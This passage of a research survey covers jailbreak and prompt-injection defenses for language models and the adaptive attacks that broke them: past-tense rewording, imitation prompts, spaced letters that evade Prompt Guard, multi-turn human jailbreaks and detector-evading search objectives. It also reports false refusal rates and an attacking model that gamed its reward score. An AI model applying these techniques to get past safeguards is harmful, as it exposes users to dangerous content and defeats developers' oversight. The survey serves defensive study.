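| Paraphrasing by ChatGPT | 100%, then 10.2% | 100%, then 37.5% | 99.6%, then 17.9% |
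| Example refusals | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 6.7% | 1.8%, then 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 100%, then 0% | 100%, then 6.7% | 100%, then 24.2% |

The adaptive attacks were simple. To get past paraphrasing, the attackers wrote a prompt asking the paraphraser, ChatGPT, to copy the suffix exactly, and it often did. The perplexity filter scored the whole prompt, so they got past it by repeating a dull story about a trip to the grocery store five times before the question.

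The example refusals were four questions about purple, each followed by a statement that the model could not answer. They barely helped on two of the models, even against the old suffixes. On Vicuna they stopped all the old suffixes, but not all the new ones that the attackers found by running GCG again with the examples in place.

A plain instruction failed in the same way. Kim and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the models not to output the word, whatever the input. Two of the models hardly resisted the existing suffixes. Llama-2-Chat resisted them 86.3% of the time, but this fell to 0.7% when GCG optimized the suffixes with the instruction in place.

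### Why output filtering held

One defense, an output filter, withstood the Purple Problem. It withholds any finished answer that contains "purple". The other defenses check the prompt for signs of an attack or try to make the model respond well to every prompt, but an attacker can vary the prompt endlessly. The output filter does not depend on the prompt because it checks the answer for the word the attacker wants.

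It is guaranteed to succeed here because the definition is perfect and a program can check it instantly. No such check exists for bomb-making instructions. As a stand-in for a real definition, Kim and colleagues applied HarmBench's classifier for harmful answers to Llama-2-Chat's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions. The classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers, including one that named Switzerland and the Netherlands as the first destinations of Huguenot refugees.

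Even the purple definition has a gap if the aim is to block the word however it is spelled. When Kim and colleagues attacked Llama-2-Chat, they got it to write "purple" in odd mixtures of capital and small letters, which their rule counts as safe. A jailbroken model might similarly encode a harmful answer so that a filter can't read it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also mentions this problem. Filtering complete answers also makes users wait for the whole text instead of watching it appear.

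Kim and colleagues also argue that most jailbreak benchmarks test how well a defense enforces a definition of unsafe output, without examining the definition itself. DecodingTrust, for example, measures how often a model writes toxic text according to Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. Using the same detector as an output filter cut the toxicity of five models from between 32% and 92% to zero. The filtered models got a perfect score because the filter and the benchmark shared a definition of toxicity, and they would have done so even if that definition were poor.

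### R2D2: training against a moving attack

The suffix training in the Purple Problem used a fixed collection of attacks. Jain and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023 with a fixed set of harmful prompts, without success. A stronger version updates the attacks as the model changes, as adversarial training does for image classifiers. Doing this for language models was impractical because GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt, even against a small model.

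In February 2024 Mazeika and colleagues found a way to reduce the cost. They published it together with HarmBench, which contains 510 forbidden behaviors and a common procedure for comparing attacks. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout the training and improves them a little at a time:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, against the model in its current state.
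2. Adjust the model to make the harmful opening that GCG wants less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Train it on ordinary conversations at the same time so that it stays useful.
3. Return to step 1. After every 50 rounds, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts.

For an attack prompt x, a harmful opening t and a refusal r, the two safety terms in step 2 are

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x)) and L_toward = −log p(r | x)

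The first is the reverse of GCG's loss. It becomes very large when the model is almost certain to begin with the harmful opening, and approaches zero when that opening is unlikely. The full training took 500 rounds, or 16 hours on eight GPUs.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for the Llama 2 model of the same size. The 5.9% was GCG's lowest success rate against any of the 33 models in HarmBench's comparison. Unlike Kim and colleagues' retrained models, R2D2 achieved this result against suffixes that GCG had optimized on the finished model. The average success rate of all attacks against R2D2 was the third lowest in the comparison.

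Mazeika and colleagues warned that the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests, and TAP, a related attack that explores several lines of revision at once, succeeded on 61%. The researchers suggested that training might have to include several different attacks.

### Simple adaptive attacks

The warning proved justified in April 2024, when *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) introduced PRS, an attack fitted to each model. A leading conference accepted the paper the following year.

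In the basic version, the handwritten template sets rules for how the answer should begin and which words it must not contain. A random search changes a 25-token suffix and keeps each change that makes the model more likely to start with "Sure". The search needs only the probabilities of the model's next word, not gradients. For difficult requests, it starts from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

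The basic version of the attack broke many models but did poorly against R2D2. The attackers tried 50 requests from AdvBench and counted an attempt as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest harm rating.

| Attack on R2D2 | Success |
|---|---|
| Template alone | 8% |
| Template and optimized suffix | 12% |
| Prompt with an example to imitate | 90% |
| The same, with an optimized suffix | 100% |

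R2D2 had therefore learned to resist not only GCG but also suffixes from a different search program, attached to a long template it had never seen. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that its training had taught it to refuse one kind of prompt, a request followed by a suffix. They switched to a prompt that showed the model an example of a harmful answer and invited it to continue in the same way. This worked nine times out of ten before they had optimized anything.

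The same prompt was less effective on other models, such as Llama-2-Chat, so testing R2D2 with the attacks that worked best on those models would have missed its main weakness. Andriushchenko and colleagues also reached 100% on nearly every other leading model, but with different methods. On Claude, for example, they used a feature that let developers write the beginning of the model's answer. They concluded that testing with even a large collection of static attacks, like the one in HarmBench, can make a model seem much more robust than it is.

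### The past tense

Three months later, two of the three researchers showed that putting a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to get a harmful answer. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. They also tried the future tense.

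| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing twenty attempts raised the attack's success rate, but a single attempt already worked on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. The rate also depended on the judge. When Llama 3 judged the answers, the past tense succeeded on 65% of requests with GPT-4o and 25% with Claude. Some answers were probably too general to help a criminal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this especially with OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, which often gave less detail.

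The study also gives a small example of a patch that worked against one attack but not another. With Llama 3 as the judge, GCG suffixes computed on Vicuna and requests reworded in the past tense each succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5. On OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, GCG, which had been public for a year, succeeded on only 1% of requests, while the past tense succeeded on 65%.

Safety training carries over to some inputs it never covered. Other studies had found that models trained to refuse in English also refuse in other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guess that a model represents an idea similarly in different languages but must represent past and present differently. They didn't test this. It's also possible that the training data included too few harmful questions about the past, or that models treat such questions as history.

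### What training on the past tense stopped

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the resulting models on the other 50 requests. They measured false positives with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
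|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred training examples were enough to stop the attack, even for requests that were not in the training data. But the first version to bring the attack's success rate down to 0% also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Those requests were borderline cases, so ordinary users would have met fewer refusals. The 2% mixture may be the better compromise. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against it, roughly as many as against Llama 3, but it wrongly refused far fewer requests than Llama 3, which refused 19%.

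Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the retrained models on direct requests and on the past tense but reported no results for the future tense or any other rewording, so it is unknown whether the training stopped other attacks. The retrained models also refused more harmless requests, which shows that the effect was not limited to one verb form. They may have become more cautious in general and resisted some other attacks as well. In the Purple Problem, however, training on one attack weakened resistance to a different kind of input, questions in French. The researchers already had future-tense questions, so running the retrained models on them could settle the matter with little extra work.

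Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought recognizing harmful outputs would be easier than patching every possible input. The alternatives they named included a technique that had appeared a month before their study.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) presented the circuit-breaker defense. Andy Zou had also led the work on the GCG attack. The paper argued that refusal training and adversarial training share a weakness. Both teach a model to refuse certain prompts but leave it able to write the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still obtain that answer.

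Circuit breakers target that ability. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, as it processes text. The idea is that a model about to write bomb-making instructions will have similar representations whichever jailbreak was used. If training disrupts those representations, the model should produce nonsense instead, even if the attack is new.

The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that led to them, so that the model learns to react to the answer and not to the prompt. The other contains ordinary conversations, refusals and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If h₀ is the original model's representation of a text and h is the new model's, the loss is

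L = a · max(0, cos(h₀, h)) + b · ‖h₀ − h‖

The first term applies to the harmful texts and pushes the new representation away from the old one until the cosine between them falls from 1 (same direction) to 0 (right angles). The second term applies to the harmless texts and keeps their representations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

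Zou and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral, an open model. The circuit breaker training used no jailbreak prompts from the attacks in the table.

| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Attacker writes the answer's opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
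| Attacker alters the model's input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

R2D2 did slightly better than Mistral with circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but much worse against most other attacks. It scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.6 for the original Mistral and 7.5 for the version with circuit breakers. On Llama 3, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate across ten kinds of test from 38.1% to 3.8%. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other techniques, reduced it to 0.8%.

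Based on this evidence, Zou and colleagues called the defense "attack-agnostic" and hoped to leave behind the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. In this report's terms, they claimed to have a method rather than a patch. They limited the claim to single exchanges and to content that a model should never produce. The protection also depended on the harmful texts in the training set. A model trained on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, resisted requests in that category well but requests in distant categories less well. Defenders using this method therefore still have to foresee the kinds of harm, though not every attack.

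### The first critics

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the last row of that table. A model converts each token into a vector before processing it, and a white-box attacker can adjust the vectors directly instead of choosing among real tokens. In other fields, such attacks had nearly always succeeded when the adjustment was unlimited, so a success rate of 15.7%, or 9.6% on Llama 3, suggested that the attack was weak.

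In July 2024 they repeated the test with a different optimization procedure, which was less sensitive to its settings, and started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. These two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. When they also had the model generate 20 answers during each attack instead of one at the end, the rate reached 100% on both.

Both sides acknowledged that this attack is unrealistic against a model that a company keeps on its own servers. It does matter for open models, whose users can alter the vectors. The attack also succeeded every time against Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so it did not reveal a flaw specific to circuit breakers. It did show that Zou and colleagues' figures for this attack depended more on the attack's settings than on the defense. Schwinn and Geisler added that others were already finding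 handwritten jailbreaks that worked, including one that put spaces into the harmful text.

### People with half an hour

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, hired experienced testers to talk to defended versions of Llama 3 through an ordinary chat window. Zou and colleagues had left out this approach. The testers could send as many messages as they liked but could not see the model's internals.

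Each tester had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 requests from HarmBench. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o checked every jailbreak the reviewers approved.

The human testers broke the model with circuit breakers on 51.7% of the requests. Six automated attacks together broke it on 8.3%, counting a request as broken if any one of them worked. Cygnet had looked safer than the circuit-breaker model in automated tests, and Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate against it for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, but the testers broke it on 70.4% of the requests. A successful jailbreak took them about 14 minutes on average with circuit breakers and 17 with Cygnet.

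More than 90% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message. In one common tactic, the tester spreads the forbidden request over several messages that each look harmless. In another, the tester first gets the model to write a true and harmless text, then asks for its opposite in unusual characters. Li and colleagues suggest that the defenses failed partly because their training had not included long conversations. Circuit breakers should in principle work regardless of how a model arrives at a harmful answer. One possible reason they did not is that harmful text built up over several messages produces different representations from the finished answers in the training set, but nobody had measured this.

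Li and colleagues stress that the human and automated figures are not directly comparable. Up to three people worked on each request, they could adjust how random the model's answers were, and their time cost far more than a run of GCG. They also worked only on defended models, so the study doesn't show how much harder circuit breakers made their job. On the other hand, a real attacker wants the answer to one question, not 240, and can spend longer than half an hour on it.

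Automated attacks caught up the following year, when Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers as well.

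## Detectors trained on known attacks, 2024 to 2026

A classifier trained on collected attacks can flag new prompts that resemble its examples, whereas a blocklist catches only the words on it. Developers build such a classifier by training a small language model on thousands of labeled prompts to predict whether each is an attack or harmless. The classifier then screens prompts before they reach the chatbot. Some newer detectors check the chatbot's internal representations for patterns that jailbreaks tend to produce.

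Labels mark which prompts are attacks but not why, so a classifier may learn to recognize harmful aims, or just words and formats that happen to be common in its training data, much as one image detector relied on the borders of handwritten digits. Two tests help show which it has learned. A detector that recognizes harm should allow a harmless request written in the style of an attack and flag a harmful request written in a style it has never seen.

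### Prompt-Guard-86M

In July 2024, Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M with its Llama 3.1 models. It was a small Microsoft model that Meta had trained to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. Within days, the security company Robust Intelligence found a way past it, which it describes in *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024).

The company's researchers compared Prompt Guard with the original Microsoft model, token by token. Meta's training had changed the vectors for some words found in known attacks but had barely changed those for single letters. The researchers therefore took 450 harmful prompts, removed the punctuation and put spaces between the letters. Chatbots could still read the altered prompts, but Prompt Guard, which had flagged all 450 originals, flagged only one of them.

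Vumetric's *Meta's AI safety system defeated by the space bar* (2024) appeared on July 29, about a week after the release. According to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, the company had told Meta and opened a public issue the week before. Meta acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix. A later version of the company's post, Cisco's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier*, states that Meta fixed it.

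Prompt Guard also flagged most harmless prompts, which makes its 100% starting point less impressive. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in collections of prompt injections and harmless text, and picked out 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences that each contained one to three of these words. They tested several detectors on these sentences, on ordinary harmless prompts and on real attacks.

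| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Harmless sentences with attack words passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

Prompt Guard flagged all but three of the 339 sentences. A detector that flags nearly three-quarters of ordinary harmless prompts will catch most attacks whether or not it can distinguish them from harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3, also from Meta, flagged too little, but the comparison is unfair because Meta built it to recognize harmful content, and many prompt injections contain none.

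Li and Liu's results are strong evidence that Prompt Guard had learned what attacks look like. The attack with spaced letters is weaker evidence, because Prompt Guard may have been unable to decode the text, like the filters described in *Jailbroken*. However, Robust Intelligence found that training had barely changed Prompt Guard's vectors for emojis and special characters, which suggested that detection depended on the meaning of words and not on tricks with symbols.

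Developers can make detectors rely less on such shortcuts. Li and Liu first made the problem worse in their own detector, InjecGuard, by adding attacks in underrepresented formats, such as emails and spreadsheets, to its training data. The detector then caught 76% of attacks, up from 70%, but let through only 64% of harmless sentences containing attack words, down from 75%. To find the biases, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. It then let through 87% of the harmless sentences containing attack words and caught slightly more attacks than before. The finished detector, later renamed PIGuard, was among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025.

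### After the fix

Evasions continued after Meta's fix. *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025), a notice from the security company Mindgard, reports that attackers could fully evade Prompt Guard or greatly reduce its accuracy. Mindgard, which also studied guardrail evasion with Lancaster University, told Meta about the problem on March 11, 2025, and published the notice two days later.

On April 29 Meta announced a successor, Prompt Guard 2, as part of a package of safeguards that the company uses in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a universal jailbreak detector". Five weeks later, *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) showed that Prompt Guard 2 removes spaces from a prompt before processing it but still depends heavily on a few telltale words, and that attackers can mislead it.

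In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026), an independent developer, found similar weaknesses in his own open-source scanner, prompt-shield. He ran its rules on 8,276 prompt injections from three academic test sets. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks that lacked telltale keywords.

Two more elaborate detectors in the scanner did well only on familiar attacks. One borrows a technique for comparing DNA sequences to match prompts with known attacks, even when an attacker has swapped some words for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of 20 once the attacker knew which synonyms it recognized. The other looks for a sudden change of writing style inside a document. It had a perfect score on documents generated for the project, but missed all 30 attacks in a new set of 50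 business documents. The scanner's other components together caught 22 of those 30.

### JBShield

A detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity might avoid these problems, because that activity already encodes what the prompt means. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, based on the idea that a jailbroken request still registers as harmful inside the model, but the jailbreak adds a second signal that makes the model comply anyway.

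JBShield looks for both signals in the model's representation of the last token of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues calibrated it with 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks from each attack family. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracted the representations, and took the direction that best accounts for the differences as the "toxic" direction. The main difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts gave them the "jailbreak" direction. For a new prompt x with representation h(x), the two scores are

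s_toxic = cos(h(x) − average harmless prompt, toxic direction)

s_jailbreak = cos(h(x) − average harmful prompt, jailbreak direction)

JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It can then shift the model's representations toward the toxic direction and away from the jailbreak direction, so the model gives a safe answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models with nine attacks, including GCG, PAIR and the genetic AutoDAN. The detector was right 95% of the time on average, and changing the representations cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

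They also tested attacks that they called adaptive. They modified the searches in GCG, AutoDAN and LLM-Fuzzer to also weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. On Llama 3, none of the three attacks succeeded on any of 50 prompts. But the AutoDAN version succeeded 18% of the time on the smaller Vicuna model, and the GCG version succeeded 14% of the time on Mistral.

The evidence on what JBShield learned is mixed. On Mistral, its accuracy usually stayed above 84% when Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on one attack family and tested it on another, which suggests it had found something that different jailbreaks share. But the words most closely associated with the jailbreak direction varied by family. They included "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN's role-play prompts and "decode" for Base64, which describe how the attack disguises a request rather than what makes the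 request harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones. JBShield should have let these through, because it is meant to flag a prompt only if the toxic signal is also present.

| Model | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 81% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 81% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 9% |
| Llama 3 | 7% |
| Llama 2 | 3% |

The toxic score mostly followed the content of the request on three models, but on the other two it apparently responded to the role-play text around the request. A developer who tested only Llama 3 would not have noticed that the same method detected harmfulness in some models and the appearance of an attack in others.

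### The 2026 re-examination

In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar returned to Llama 3, the model on which no adaptive attack had worked. Zhang and colleagues had not described their adaptive search in detail or released its code, and ordinary GCG did not get past the detector, so Derya and Sunar designed a new objective for the search. They targeted the model's representations directly rather than an answer that began with "Sure", using earlier research which had found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses.

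They tried several objectives on 100 requests from HarmBench and counted an attack as a success only if the model gave a harmful answer and JBShield did not flag the prompt. They calculated success rates from only the requests for which the search produced a suffix. The last column here gives the rates recalculated for all 100 requests.

| What the search reduced | Suffixes produced | Success among these | Successes per 100 requests |
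|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal only | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score only | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Both scores equally | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| Toxic score only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusal signal and toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Reducing both scores may seem the obvious way to attack a detector that uses both, but it worked poorly. Changes to the suffix that lowered one score tended to raise the other. The effort was also unnecessary, because lowering either score is enough to avoid detection. The final attack drove the toxic score below its threshold every time in the strongest setting and left the jailbreak score high. Its objective was roughly

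loss = alignment with the refusal direction + (toxic score)²

Squaring the toxic score makes its influence fade as it approaches zero, so the search can then concentrate on refusal. Derya and Sunar concluded that a successful attack needs both parts. Their figures support this only weakly, since lowering the toxic score alone succeeded on as many of the 100 requests as using both parts.

The final attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings. When JBShield also altered the model's representations, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not stop the attack, which succeeded between 44% and 64% of the time.

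These results count against the idea that the toxic score measures harmfulness itself, because the model wrote harmful answers while the score was in the harmless range. But about half of the suffixes that only lowered the toxic score got past the detector without producing a harmful answer. The score may track something the model needs to understand the request, or the model may have refused.

### A repair that needs no jailbreak examples

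Derya and Sunar noticed that their attack left a different trace. It changed the refusal signal in the middle layers, but later layers partly restored it. Ordinary prompts, harmless or harmful, did not show this inconsistency.

Their repair, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It compares these with the typical pattern for harmless prompts and the typical pattern for plainly harmful ones. If d₊ and d₋ are the distances to the two patterns, adjusted for how much the numbers normally vary together, the score is

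M(x) = min(d₊, d₋)

RTV flags prompts that are far from the patterns of both harmless and harmful prompts. It lets plain harmful requests through because the model's own training should make it refuse them. Calibration requires harmless and harmful prompts but no jailbreaks, so the detector can't memorize known attacks.

RTV caught all 164 prompts that the new attack produced. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and succeeded on 7% of requests, using 13 times as many search steps. The attacker has to weaken the refusal signal to get an answer but keep it looking normal to avoid detection. The search used an average of 515 of its 600 permitted steps, so a longer search might do somewhat better. But the successful searches took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that most of the others were not close to succeeding.

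The 7% figure doesn't describe every attacker's chances. The table compares detection rates for existing attacks on Llama 3.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |

RTV missed 42% of PAIR's prompts, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. Derya and Sunar explain that fluent prompts like these produce representations close to those of harmless ones. JBShield did better partly because it was given 30 examples from each attack family, and its developers assumed that the defender knows which family to expect. RTV's threshold flags about 5% of ordinary prompts, well above the 1% that Google's researchers had considered high. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama 3.

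### Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, September 2026

The detectors described so far mostly look for signs of an attack. Llama Guard 3 looks for harmful content instead, so it is more likely to have learned to recognize harm. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested it in September 2026 along with SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules in a memory of known risks.

The first tests used fixed prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open Chinese model. Adding Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plain HarmBench requests from 25.9% to 2.8%, and that of a set of existing attack prompts from 25.6% to 8.2%. On WildJailbreak, another prompt collection, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 29.3%.

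Le and colleagues then used two adaptive attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which send prompts to the defended model and revise them based on its answers. The last column gives results for their own defense, Self-Evolving Defense (SED).

| Model and attack | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
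| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Llama Guard 3 made almost no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo's success against DeepSeek's model. The guards helped more in some other cases, such as X-Teaming's attacks on Kimi K3, where Llama Guard 3 nearly halved the success rate. Still, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded far less often against an unguarded GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 than against DeepSeek's model with either guard.

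Llama Guard 3 stopped most plainly worded requests, so it had learned something about harmful content. It doesn't seem to have learned a list of suspicious words, since it let through 99.7% of Li and Liu's harmless sentences. The WildJailbreak result suggests that it recognizes harm much less reliably when the wording conceals the harm, even if nobody has adapted the prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo can keep searching for such wording. It is unclear from the success rates whether SafeHarbor failed because its rules described past attacks too narrowly or because the model didn't apply them.

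SED is designed to adapt to new attacks by learning from each failure. After every conversation, a language model judges whether the defended model did something harmful. If it did, SED writes a general rule about what to check next time. It later adds the most relevant rules to the defended model's instructions, without changing any parameters.

SED had an advantage over the fixed guards because it could learn from earlier successful attacks in the same test. A company facing persistent attackers could have that advantage too, but only if the judge detects the successful attacks. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model that had just been jailbroken, running with a separate prompt. SED also starts with no rules unless the developer supplies some, so the first attackers to use a new technique may succeed before SED has written a rule against it.

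## Twelve defenses tested by adaptive attackers, and attacks designed by AI, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 two teams tested many defenses with attacks adapted to them. Most of these defenses target prompt injection, which can make an agent (a model that uses tools such as email) leak data or send money. Developers defend against jailbreaks with much the same techniques, including perplexity filters, paraphrasing, added instructions, detectors and further training.

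### Eight defenses broken with GCG

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna and Llama 3 (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). In each of 100 test cases, the agent read outside material, such as a product review, that contained an instruction to use a harmful tool. Without a defense, the instruction alone worked 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama 3 agent.

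The attackers then used GCG to add a string to the instruction, and changed the search to suit each defense. Against a detector, they gave GCG a second objective that rewarded strings the detector was likely to label harmless. Against a perplexity filter, they used the AutoDAN program that writes from left to right. Against paraphrasing, they used the two-step search that Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues devised in 2023. The other defenses added instructions or delimiters to the prompt, or trained the model to ignore injections, and running GCG against the defended agent was enough for these.

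Every attack succeeded more than half the time. A detector from the security company Protect AI flagged 61% of the bare instructions, but only 1% of the versions optimized for Vicuna and 10% of those optimized for Llama 3. Zhan and colleagues also tested the two defenses aimed at optimized strings against strings computed with GCG without taking the defense into account.

| Defense and agent | Ordinary GCG string | Adapted string |
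|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama 3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama 3 | 8% | 54% |

Adapting the string made the least difference for paraphrasing on Vicuna, probably because that agent often obeyed the instruction without any string. The attackers had white-box access to the agent and the defense, which few real attackers have. They also faced only one defense at a time, and they suggest that combining several detectors might catch more attacks.

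### An attack loop with four versions

Seven months later, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, mostly without gradients. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They didn't propose a fundamentally new attack. Instead, they describe most existing adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

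1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the candidates, or the procedure that writes them, and repeat.

GCG and PAIR both fit this description. The researchers used a gradient version of the loop, ordinary GCG, only against RPO because they think gradient methods are still unreliable for text.

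In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training has five rounds to attack the defended system. In each round it writes a prompt and receives the system's answer and a score. The model goes through 32 of these sessions per test case and is then trained to write more prompts like those that scored well. Its first prompts against one defense, Data Sentinel, all failed, but midway through training it produced a few that partly worked and quickly improved them.

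A high score did not always mean a real success. Against another defense, StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, exploiting the fact that language models generally tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

The search version kept a pool of candidate prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read some earlier attempts and their results, then wrote new ones. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure wouldn't show which attempts had come close. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. In the fourth version, people wrote the attacks.

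### The defenses and the results

Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that cover four classes of technique:

- Prompting. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimized suffix.
- Training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in outside material. Nasr and colleagues also put circuit breakers here, although that training relied mainly on harmful answers, not attack prompts.
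- Filtering. Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen text for attacks.
- Secret knowledge. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The researchers tested eight of the twelve defenses on an 80-scenario version of AgentDojo, a test set in which an agent does office work while reading material that an attacker may have altered. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the agent for all the prompt-injection defenses except MetaSecAlign. The earlier figures for RPO, circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign come from their developers, and the others come from AgentDojo's static attack.

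| Class | Defense | Static or earlier attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 0% (GCG) | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 3.8% (average) | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% |
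| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

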